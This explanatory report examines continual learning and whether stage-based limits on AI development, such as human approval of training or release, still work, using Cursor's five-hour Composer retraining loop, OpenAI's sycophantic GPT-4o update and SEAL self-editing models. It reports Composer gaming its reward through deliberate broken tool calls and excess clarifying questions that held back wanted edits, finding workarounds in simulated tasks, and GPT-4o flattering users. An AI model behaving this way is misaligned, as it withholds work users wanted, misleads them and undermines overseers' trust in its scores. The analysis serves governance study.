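# Continual learning, self-adapting models and stage-based limits on AI development

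## How models are trained and released, and what a stage-based limit reserves for people

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by what it encounters in use, without retraining from scratch. Most AI products use models that do not learn this way. A company trains a model, stops training, tests the result and serves that same version to everyone until the next one is ready. Many proposals for keeping people in charge of AI development rely on this sequence. They set stage-based limits, which reserve a specific step, such as the start of training or the release of the finished model, for a human decision. These limits work only if people can identify the step, but a system that keeps learning after release may have no such step, or may repeat it several times a day.

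### From pretraining to release

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text, cut into short pieces known as tokens, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers inside the function that determine how it responds; a large model has many billions of them. Training changes the weights. A program scores how wrong the model was on some examples, as a single number known as the loss, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller. With θ for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one update is

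θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight rises.

Developers usually run this procedure in three phases. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge body of text, and the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the actual next token. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a human rater, a second model or an automatic check (such as running a program's tests) scores each attempt. That score is the reward, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Throughout, developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at one moment.

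Developers can also adjust a model with fewer computing resources by leaving its weights alone and training an adapter, a small set of added weights. In the LoRA method, a block of weights W with, say, 4,096 rows and columns stays as it is, and the model computes with W + BA, where B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4 percent as many as in W. An adapter is easy to remove, and it can change a model's behaviour while the original weights, and any record of them, stay the same.

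The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence for developing and releasing a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights. Evaluators then run standard tests on the frozen model and try to provoke harmful behaviour from it, and the company releases the version they tested. Users' conversations may still shape a later version, but only after the company has collected the feedback, trained again and tested again. Because of the freeze, a government institute that tests a model before release is testing the same model that people will use. Outsiders must partly take this on trust, since companies reveal little about how often they change the model behind a product.

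### What a stage-based limit reserves

The sequence contains four decisions that a rule can reserve for people:

- starting a training run
- choosing the data and the rewards
- accepting the result, which means picking a checkpoint and judging it good enough to use
- releasing it, to the public or to the company's own staff

Controlling one of these does not give someone control over the others. The person who approves the start of a run has not seen the model it will produce, and someone who approves only the release may know little about what the rewards encouraged.

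The best-known limit on self-improvement comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials were enthusiastic. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bars AI systems from copying themselves, improving themselves or creating new systems of equal or greater ability "without explicit human approval and assistance".

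The sentence does not specify which of the four decisions needs approval. A person could approve the start of a process in which a system then improves itself a thousand times, or approve each of the thousand results, and either would satisfy the wording. "Assistance" is the stricter term, because it requires someone to take part in the work as well as permit it. The statement also does not define improvement, so it is unclear whether an agent that writes itself a useful note has improved itself. IDAIS is more specific elsewhere, where it calls on governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, which ties a duty to one identifiable event.

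A bill that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned in September 2026 would turn a similar idea into American law. Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, relied on CNBC's account of a summary of the bill because her outlet had not seen the text. The Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The same agency would license training and deployment, so the plan covers the first and last of the four decisions. How often the agency had to approve updates would depend on the final wording of "activity". It could approve a method of updating once, but it could hardly keep up if it had to approve every update to a constantly learning model.

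Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted its own limit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, as one of five principles for legislation. As a first step, Anthropic pledges that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, "we will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Because the wait begins when training ends, the pledge gives no starting date for a model whose training never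 quite ends.

The same announcement included a clearer example of people controlling when a run starts. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will wait longer if its security work is not good enough by then. The Straits Times also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is closer to people improving an AI with its help than to the possibility described in the Beijing statement, of an AI improving itself with human assistance, so much of it may fall outside a rule against unapproved self-improvement.

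A more exact rule appeared on the forum LessWrong in November 2026. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a company should file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, then wait at least X calendar days before using that checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so it no longer matches if even one weight changes. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early for one specific incident.

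The developer could keep training the same weights during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too but decided against it, partly because it would give developers a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. The limit therefore applies to use, and it is tied to something an auditor can check. But if a company updated its model daily and X were 10, its staff would always be working with a version at least ten days old, and the auditor would receive a new filing every day. By contrast, an agent that learned by writing notes to itself could change its behaviour for months while its hash stayed the same.

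Some proposals on self-improvement don't include an approval step. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) would bar any organisation from starting fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, halt it. That condition could continue to apply after the start, however often the system changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* goes further and rules out designs that let a system improve itself autonomously. In Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the federal government track AI self-improvement as it develops, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

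### Levels of continual learning

The difficulty that continual learning creates for such rules depends on where a system stores what it has learned. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of learning and contrasts them with a frozen system, which does not learn.

| Level | Where the lesson is kept | How long it lasts | Example |
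|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nowhere | It does not carry over | Each question is answered afresh |
| In-context | In the context window, the text the model is working from | Until the session ends | A chatbot that heeds a correction made earlier in the chat |
| Storage-based | In an external store that the system reads and writes | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; an agent's files of skills |
| Parameter-based | In the system's parameters, chiefly the model's weights | Across sessions | A model whose weights change in response to its use |

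In their notation, z_{s,t} is everything the system carries at turn t of session s: earlier messages, stored memories and weights. Its answer to an input x is drawn from the distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value, so the same input always produces the same distribution of answers, regardless of who asks or when. In a learning system, z changes in different ways for different users. Two copies identical at release can diverge because a chemistry teacher used one and a security researcher used the other. A developer can also combine what the copies learn and update one central model for everyone.

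Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and the release of a new version, since neither is continuous or automatic. They count changes to an agent's architecture as parameter-based. But for a rule about training, it is more useful to keep "parameter-based" for changes to the weights, and to group an agent that rewrites its own code with the storage-based systems, because its weights do not change.

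The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay defines continual learning more narrowly still, excluding memory. It does so because someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. This is a good reason to treat weight changes as harder to undo, but a weaker one for leaving memory out of a rule on human approval. Even without a training run, stored notes can also make a system behave differently from the version evaluators tested.

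### Why deployed weights have stayed fixed

In-context and storage-based learning are already common in products. Changing the weights of a deployed model is much rarer. The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to overwrite old abilities as it learns new ones.

A toy model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows how this happens. Its old task is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights (1, 1) do. If we then train it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), only w₁ affects the answer, so training moves w₁ from 1 to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 for the old input. The weights (3, −1) would handle both tasks, but training on the new task alone will not find them because the loss contains no term for the old one.

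Large models have far more capacity, but they also use the same weights for many things. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that researchers have extensively documented this kind of loss in models fine-tuned for a single domain. Training on old and new examples together would fix the toy model. Developers who prepare a new version offline can do something similar, then test the result before anyone depends on it. But a model that learns live from its users trains on whatever they happen to provide, and it is often unclear what it should learn from them. For example, a user who stops complaining may be satisfied or may have given up.

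Forgetting can also make a model less safe. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, no barrier protects it from later updates. A model could therefore lose part of its safety training while getting better at its job, and the tests done before its release would no longer describe it. As of January 2026, according to the essay, continual learning at scale was fairly far off for frontier models. At least one commercial model is already an exception, a coding model that the company Cursor updates every few hours.

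### Were training and deployment ever separate?

The sequence of training followed by deployment was always something of a simplification. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy*, an older LessWrong post, separates the contrast into several properties. In training, the weights change, mistakes do little harm, the model is usually shut off from the outside world, and developers have a fair idea of what inputs it will receive. In deployment, the reverse tends to be true of each. But these properties don't always occur together. A robot that learns by trial and error can wreck expensive hardware during training, and OpenAI's WebGPT used the live web while it was still learning. A company may also use a half-trained model for serious internal work while continuing to train it. The post recommends stating which property an argument depends on, but describes the two-phase picture as still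 usually a good approximation at the time.

One commenter argued instead that developers should have a separate testing phase, with fixed weights and a sealed environment, and that people concerned with governance should fight to keep the phases sharply apart. The author largely agreed but doubted that anyone could securely seal off a very powerful system. The commenter is right that the boundary between phases is partly a choice. This matters for stage-based limits because a law could require developers to keep that boundary. How burdensome such a law would be depends on how much a system gains by learning in use, which varies greatly from case to case.

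### Five questions for each case

The terms "training" and "release" may be too coarse for a system that learns in use, so it helps to ask about each change directly. In the last question, "promotion" is when a changed model or agent starts to serve users or other agents. The ordinary release of a frozen model serves as a baseline.

1. **What changes?** In an ordinary release, the weights. Elsewhere it may be an adapter, a file of notes, or the code and tools around the model.
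2. **How long does the change last?** A released version stays until the company replaces it. Other changes vanish at the end of a task.
3. **Whom does it reach?** A new version reaches every user of the product, whereas a memory may affect one person.
4. **Who starts the change, and who approves it?** In the usual sequence employees do both. A learning system may start its own updates, and approval may fall to an automatic check or to nobody.
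5. **What test comes before promotion?** A frozen model can go through weeks of testing first. A model that changes every few hours cannot, unless its users wait for the improvement.

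## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor is a code editor in which programmers hand work to AI models. Its maker, also called Cursor, has its own model, Composer, an agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to retrain Composer on users' reactions. A new version can go live as often as every five hours. Composer is therefore a good commercial case for checking whether release is still a step that a rule could reserve for people.

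### The five-hour cycle

Most of Composer's training takes place before users are involved. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained it further on code and then ran reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Simulation suits coding because one computer can easily imitate another. Imitating the user is much harder, which is the main reason Jackson and colleagues give for also training on real use.

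Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions throughout the day, training them on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, an entry in a database of AI deployments, puts each cycle of training and release at 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a larger share of them.

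Composer's loop has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users behind Auto, the setting that picks a model for them.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond, over billions of tokens of use.
3. Cursor's data pipeline turns those responses into rewards.
4. A training program works out how to adjust all the weights, and applies the change.
5. The new checkpoint goes through test suites, which look for significant losses compared with the previous version.
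6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Tab illustrates the third step more simply than Composer. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for making no suggestion. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours making a suggestion only when p is above 0.25. Composer's rewards are more complicated because its work takes many steps and a user can be unhappy with it in many ways.

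CursorBench is the only test suite that Jackson and colleagues name in the fifth step. Cursor built it from its own engineers' coding sessions, with short, vague requests that call for large changes (a median of 181 lines). It scores code quality, how efficiently the agent works and how it deals with the user. A model that had become more willing to help write malware could still do well on all three.

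Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13 percent less often, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3 percent. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the number of updates that produced them. Still, a company with this many users would probably want even an automatic 2 percent improvement.

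### Why the data must come from the current model

The speed of the cycle has a technical purpose. Researchers call a model's way of choosing its actions its policy, and they call training data on-policy when the model in training also produced the data. A common form of reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R(a) ∇log π_θ(a)]

Here J is the average reward, π_θ(a) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer a, and R(a) is the reward for that answer. E is the average over the answers this same model would give. If an older version, π_old, produced the answers, they occur in different proportions, so the trainer has to multiply each term by π_θ(a)/π_old(a) to correct the average.

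That correction quickly becomes unreliable. If the old version took some action 10 percent of the time and the new one takes it 50 percent of the time, each old example of that action counts five times, which also amplifies anything accidental in the example. For a long answer, the ratios of new to old probability for all the tokens are multiplied together. If the new model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 percent more likely, the combined ratio is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

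Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data, and that progress shows only with large batches. They expect training on older data to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Complaints about last week's model may concern faults that this week's model no longer has.

This makes a review period more disruptive than it would be for a frozen model, because it would delay the learning as well as the release. If the ten-day wait that annawang proposed for companies' internal use of new checkpoints were applied to Composer while training continued, users would be reacting to a model 48 versions behind the one in training. If Cursor stopped training to wait for their reactions, it would get one update every ten days.

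### Two loopholes in the reward

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that improves a model's score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues think the risk is greater in real-time training than in simulation, because the model trains against the whole product. The model can exploit a mistake in how Cursor collects, converts or scores the data. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

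The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or use the terminal. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but the training updates alone may explain it. Each failed attempt with valid calls made similar attempts less likely, while the discarded examples had no effect, so the share of broken calls could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

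The second was less obvious. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it did not write could not count against it. Composer started to answer risky requests with clarifying questions. These are often the right response to an ambiguous request, so the excess is hard to spot in any single conversation. But nothing in the reward would eventually make asking worse than editing, and without a correction the editing rate drops steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

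In the Tab example, a reward of zero for making no suggestion teaches the model to hold back when users would rather not be interrupted. Composer's reward had a similar zero for not editing, which taught the model to hold back from work that people wanted done. It would be difficult to tell from the formula alone which effect a given zero will have.

### Do real users expose gaming?

Jackson and colleagues also argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in real-time training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to finish something and are less forgiving, so each attempt at gaming in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

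That last step is correct, but it assumes away the problem, because gaming happens where the reward differs from what users want. The company's two examples don't support the argument very well either. Staff found the excess questions by monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not explain how anyone found the broken calls. In both cases, user reactions already fed into the reward, and training on that reward produced the behaviour.

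Developers can also catch gaming without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the company removes a feature from a program and has the model rebuild it. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found both cases with agentic monitoring tools. Staff watching Composer 2's training also noticed that the model was writing long passages of reasoning in code comments. They sometimes add rewards that correct such behaviour.

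So monitoring seems to have caught many of the failures in both settings. Users do add something that a simulation lacks, because they react to failures that they can see and that bother them, such as a broken edit. But they can't react to a hidden security flaw, so the edit containing it counts as a success for as long as it stays in the codebase. Flattery is even harder for this kind of feedback to correct, because people can see it and may reward it anyway.

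### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went through an ordinary release process, with no automatic loop, and the company had already made five major updates to the model since its launch in May 2024.

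Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and tried to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. With a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

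The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, including the evaluations for behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these reports because of the positive signals from users. It now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

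The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards the company said it would let problems such as deception, hallucination and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to:

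- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch
- announce even subtle updates, together with their known limitations

The GPT-4o update went through the human approval step that many proposals include. The people who approved it had heard the warning but trusted the user data more. Adding a person to Cursor's loop would therefore achieve little if that person saw only the rewards and test scores the loop already uses. Having someone independent spend time using the model would help more, but that is hard to do in five hours.

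Recovery would also be harder in a fast loop. OpenAI began its rollback four days after it began the rollout, enough time for about 19 Composer cycles. If users liked a fault, their approval could help train each new checkpoint in that time. Cursor could still return to an old checkpoint if it had kept one, but it would first have to work out which of the roughly 19 was the last good one.

### Continual learning in commercial products at the end of 2026

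Large general-purpose models do not appear to learn this way. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that the weights of deployed frontier models were still frozen, and that Claude's memory of its users was stored in a separate database. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning by the end of 2026.

By the summer, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counted more than 20 startups built around some form of continual learning. According to the article, stored memories and revised instructions were arriving first, and a person could still approve each change. It called routine weight updates "a harder step", likely to take hold first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Coding at Cursor's scale fits that description.

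SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, would be an obvious company to extend the method to a general model, but its own releases still follow the usual sequence. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes supplemental training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with testing before deployment. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports Elon Musk's statement in November that the model had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, ahead of a limited rollout. None of this shows a leading laboratory's general model changing its weights continuously from use. But the evidence for late 2026 is patchier than for January, and companies don't have to announce such a change.

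Some claims to the contrary are weak. Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.20 early in 2026, and *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on the blog of a vendor called Basenor, inferred that the company must be using continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. Basenor's later post, *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, turned this inference into a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model from real-world use. The same post dates the first two betas to 17 February and 3 March, but ordinary training can produce two versions two weeks apart, so the dates are not evidence of live learning. Some laboratory may also be letting a model learn continuously among its own staff and releasing only frozen snapshots, but for now that is speculation.

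There is better evidence that companies serve intermediate checkpoints, versions from partway through a longer course of training, as Cursor does with every Composer version in the five-hour loop. OpenAI does something milder when it shows a candidate model to a small share of users before launch. Cursor goes further in its simulated training, where the machines that generate answers can load new weights mid-session, so the beginning and end of a session may come from different versions. If a company did this with real users, no single hash would identify the model they had been talking to.

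It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Composer 2.5 was in service on 5 November 2026, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) listed a disruption to it. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November and that the company describes the core app as unchanged. Neither that article nor Cursor's notice of the sale (2026) mentions real-time training.

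### A release decision every five hours

The five questions give similar answers for Composer and GPT-4o until they reach approval and testing.

| Question | Composer's loop | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | All the weights | The weights, after new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| How long does it last? | Until the next checkpoint, which builds on it | Until OpenAI withdrew it, days later |
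| Whom does it reach? | Users whose requests Auto sends to Composer | ChatGPT users generally |
| Who starts and approves it? | The loop starts it; Jackson and colleagues describe no human sign-off for each version | Employees do both |
| What test comes first? | Suites including CursorBench, within the five hours | Offline and safety tests, expert testing and a small A/B test |

Composer still has discrete versions whose weights are fixed between deployments, so Cursor could save each version, file its hash with an auditor or restore it later. A stage-based limit still works here in the sense that a law could attach a duty to each deployment, and an inspector could use the company's records to check compliance.

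A five-hour cycle leaves little time for a person to review each checkpoint. At full speed there would be about 34 promotions a week, and collecting the data and updating the weights take up part of each cycle. A person could look at the test scores and approve the checkpoint, but could hardly form an independent view of the model. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one could also let many small losses add up.

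People at Cursor still make some slower decisions. They choose the tests and write the reward function, and they rewrote parts of the training process after both episodes of gaming. A rule could require approval for such changes, which count as choosing the data and the rewards. This would be more practical than approving every checkpoint, but no one noticed either loophole until it was already in the training process, and an approver who read the reward function in advance might well have missed them too.

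The pace may also change. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. By then, a newer checkpoint may have replaced the one that did the work, so the data would no longer be on-policy. Cursor might have to slow the loop down, which would leave more time for review. But it is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If there were 100 of these, each updated every five hours, there would be 480 promotions a day.

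## SEAL, a model that writes its own training data

In Cursor's loop, users' reactions supply the training data, and the company's engineers decide how to turn those reactions into an update. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gives parts of both jobs to the model. In its method, SEAL, a language model writes a self-edit, which is training data, and sometimes training settings, for its own next update. SEAL is a research method, and the MIT team tested it only on small models. In MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, Zweiger describes fully deployed self-adapting models as "still far off". But SEAL separates several choices that people usually lump together as "training", which makes it useful for asking what a rule about training data would reserve for people.

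### Two nested loops

SEAL works on pairs (C, τ). The context C is the material to learn from, such as a passage of text. The test τ checks whether the model has learned it, for example with questions about the passage and their correct answers. LM_θ is the language model with weights θ.

The inner loop makes one update:

SE ~ LM_θ(· | C)

θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

In the first line, the model reads C and writes a self-edit, SE, sampled at random from its possible outputs. In the second, SFT (supervised fine-tuning) is ordinary training on the examples in SE, and θ′ is the resulting set of weights. A program then gives the updated model the test τ.

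The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The reward r is 1 if the update improved the score on τ and 0 if it did not. Training moves the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) ≈ average of r ∇log p_θ(SE | C)

where p_θ(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes this self-edit after reading C. This is the formula from Cursor's case with a self-edit in place of an answer. Since r is 0 for every failure, failures drop out of the average, and the procedure amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own successful self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, but training was unstable.

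During this training, the weights θ′ are used only to produce a score. The program then returns to θ, so the outer loop makes the model better at writing self-edits without deliberately storing the facts those edits contain. As with Composer, the scores have to come from the current model.

### From a passage to a quiz score

The researchers prompt the model to list a passage's implications. Given the invented passage "Arden's first stone bridge opened in 1874 and replaced a ferry", the model might write "Arden had no stone bridge in 1870" and "Before 1874, people in Arden crossed the river by ferry". A program then splits the list at the line breaks, making each implication a separate training document, and adds the original passage.

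The program then trains a LoRA adapter on these nine documents, the eight implications and the passage. It makes ten passes, one document at a time, for a total of 90 small updates. It then gives the updated model the question "What did Arden's first stone bridge replace?" without the passage. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Each passage has about five questions, so one more correct answer raises the passage's score by about 20 percentage points.

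In each round of the outer loop, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the program tried each self-edit three times with different random seeds. These 750 runs of the inner loop took about six hours on two H100 processors. In this experiment, only the best of the five self-edits for each passage counted as a success, and the program fine-tuned the model on those 50. The researchers ran two rounds.

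### Factual recall

The passages came from SQuAD, a collection of short texts with questions about them. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights. It can answer SQuAD questions well when given the passage, but often fails without it. Zweiger and colleagues tested it on 200 new passages with 974 questions, training it either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

| Training material | Correct, one passage at a time | Correct, 200 passages together |
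|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which is why rewriting it matters. SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by only 0.7 points in the first column, or about seven questions, and by 4.4 points in the second. Even the smaller lead is notable, since a small model's notes were as useful to it as those of a much larger model.

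Changing the human-written prompt helped even more than the outer loop did. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, accuracy was 49.4 percent, above SEAL's 47.0. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised it to 55.6. Across five prompts, the outer loop added 6 to 11 points in four cases and about 3 in the fifth. So the outer loop works with various prompts, but much of the final score depends on the human-written prompt.

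### Settings for a grid puzzle

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion weights. Here the self-edit consisted of settings, with no new text. The model chose which ready-made transformations to apply to the example grids (such as rotating or resizing them), which tokens to count in the loss, what learning rate to use (the step size η in the update formula) and how many training passes to make.

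The outer loop trained on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. For the test, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. After training, 29 of the 40 self-edits (72.5 percent) led to a correct answer. The success rate was 20 percent without the outer loop and 0 without any change to the weights. Settings designed by people reached 100 percent.

These numbers are weak evidence about performance on ARC in general. Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles that a model of this kind could solve with the best human settings, so the 100 percent largely reflects that choice. Five attempts at the same puzzle are also far from independent, which makes the test closer to eight observations than to 40. And since the human designers used one configuration for every puzzle, SEAL may have found one good configuration without learning to fit the settings to each puzzle. It did find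 its settings without being told, though, including the learning rate, which the researchers had fixed for SQuAD by trying several values.

### Forgetting, cost and the need for a test

Zweiger and colleagues report three limits. The first is forgetting. When they updated the model on eight passages in a row, keeping each update, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward was based only on the current passage.

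SEAL did much worse over a longer series of updates. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied its procedure to 100 passages in sequence, using the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. At the end, the model answered 1.3 percent of questions about earlier passages correctly, compared with 28.2 percent for the same model without any updates. Even immediately after each update, accuracy on the new passage averaged 13.7 percent, so the updates had damaged the model's general ability to answer as well as its memory.

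Wang and colleagues' own method has the model choose which of its layers to update, and it subtracts forgetting from the reward. If accuracy on the new passage is 60 percent and average accuracy on the old ones has dropped by 10 points, the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This raised accuracy well above SEAL's, to 35.4 percent on new passages and 20.5 percent on earlier ones. After 100 updates, however, the model still scored lower on the earlier passages than it had before any updates. A fixed rule of always updating the last ten layers did almost as well on earlier passages, at 20.1 percent, but worse on new ones.

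Other methods may suit long sequences better. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that one model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning quickly erased them. A model in daily use would have to handle a much longer sequence.

The second limit is computing time. Trying each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune and test a whole model to obtain one reward. This mainly slows the outer loop of training, since a model that has finished that loop can write one self-edit and apply it.

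The third limit is that every passage needs a test, and most text does not come with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. Wang and colleagues tried a reward that needs no questions, log p_θ′(C) − log p_θ(C), which measures how much more probable the text is under the updated model, again minus a penalty for forgetting. On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, the resulting model answered 42.3 percent of questions correctly, against 36.5 percent for plain sequential fine-tuning. Either approach would make SEAL easier to use on ordinary text, but people would no longer specify what the model should learn from each passage.

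### When the model also writes the instructions

In SEAL's recall experiment, a person decided that the model should list implications. Cheong, Cong and colleagues let the model make that decision too in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026). Their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote and then followed a template containing an instruction for producing the training data and training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes. The model had no record of earlier attempts in one version of the experiment, while in the other it could see an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The researchers had put human designs in the archive beforehand.

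The best human-written template, a request to rewrite the passage, scored 50.3 percent on 200 test passages. The version with the archive peaked at 45.1 percent, and the version without it peaked at 28.7 percent, about the same as the human-written "implications" template. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data in all these runs and used a different model and grader, so the scores aren't directly comparable with SEAL's.

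In the version with an archive, the first template tested had the model imagine hypothetical scenarios, with a learning rate so high that accuracy was 4.4 percent. The archive then helped the model recover. But its best template, paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, resembled a mixture of the two best human templates it had been shown, and none of its own templates displaced those two. By the last round, its five templates were nearly identical. Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors and paradoxes, an unusual way to memorise facts.

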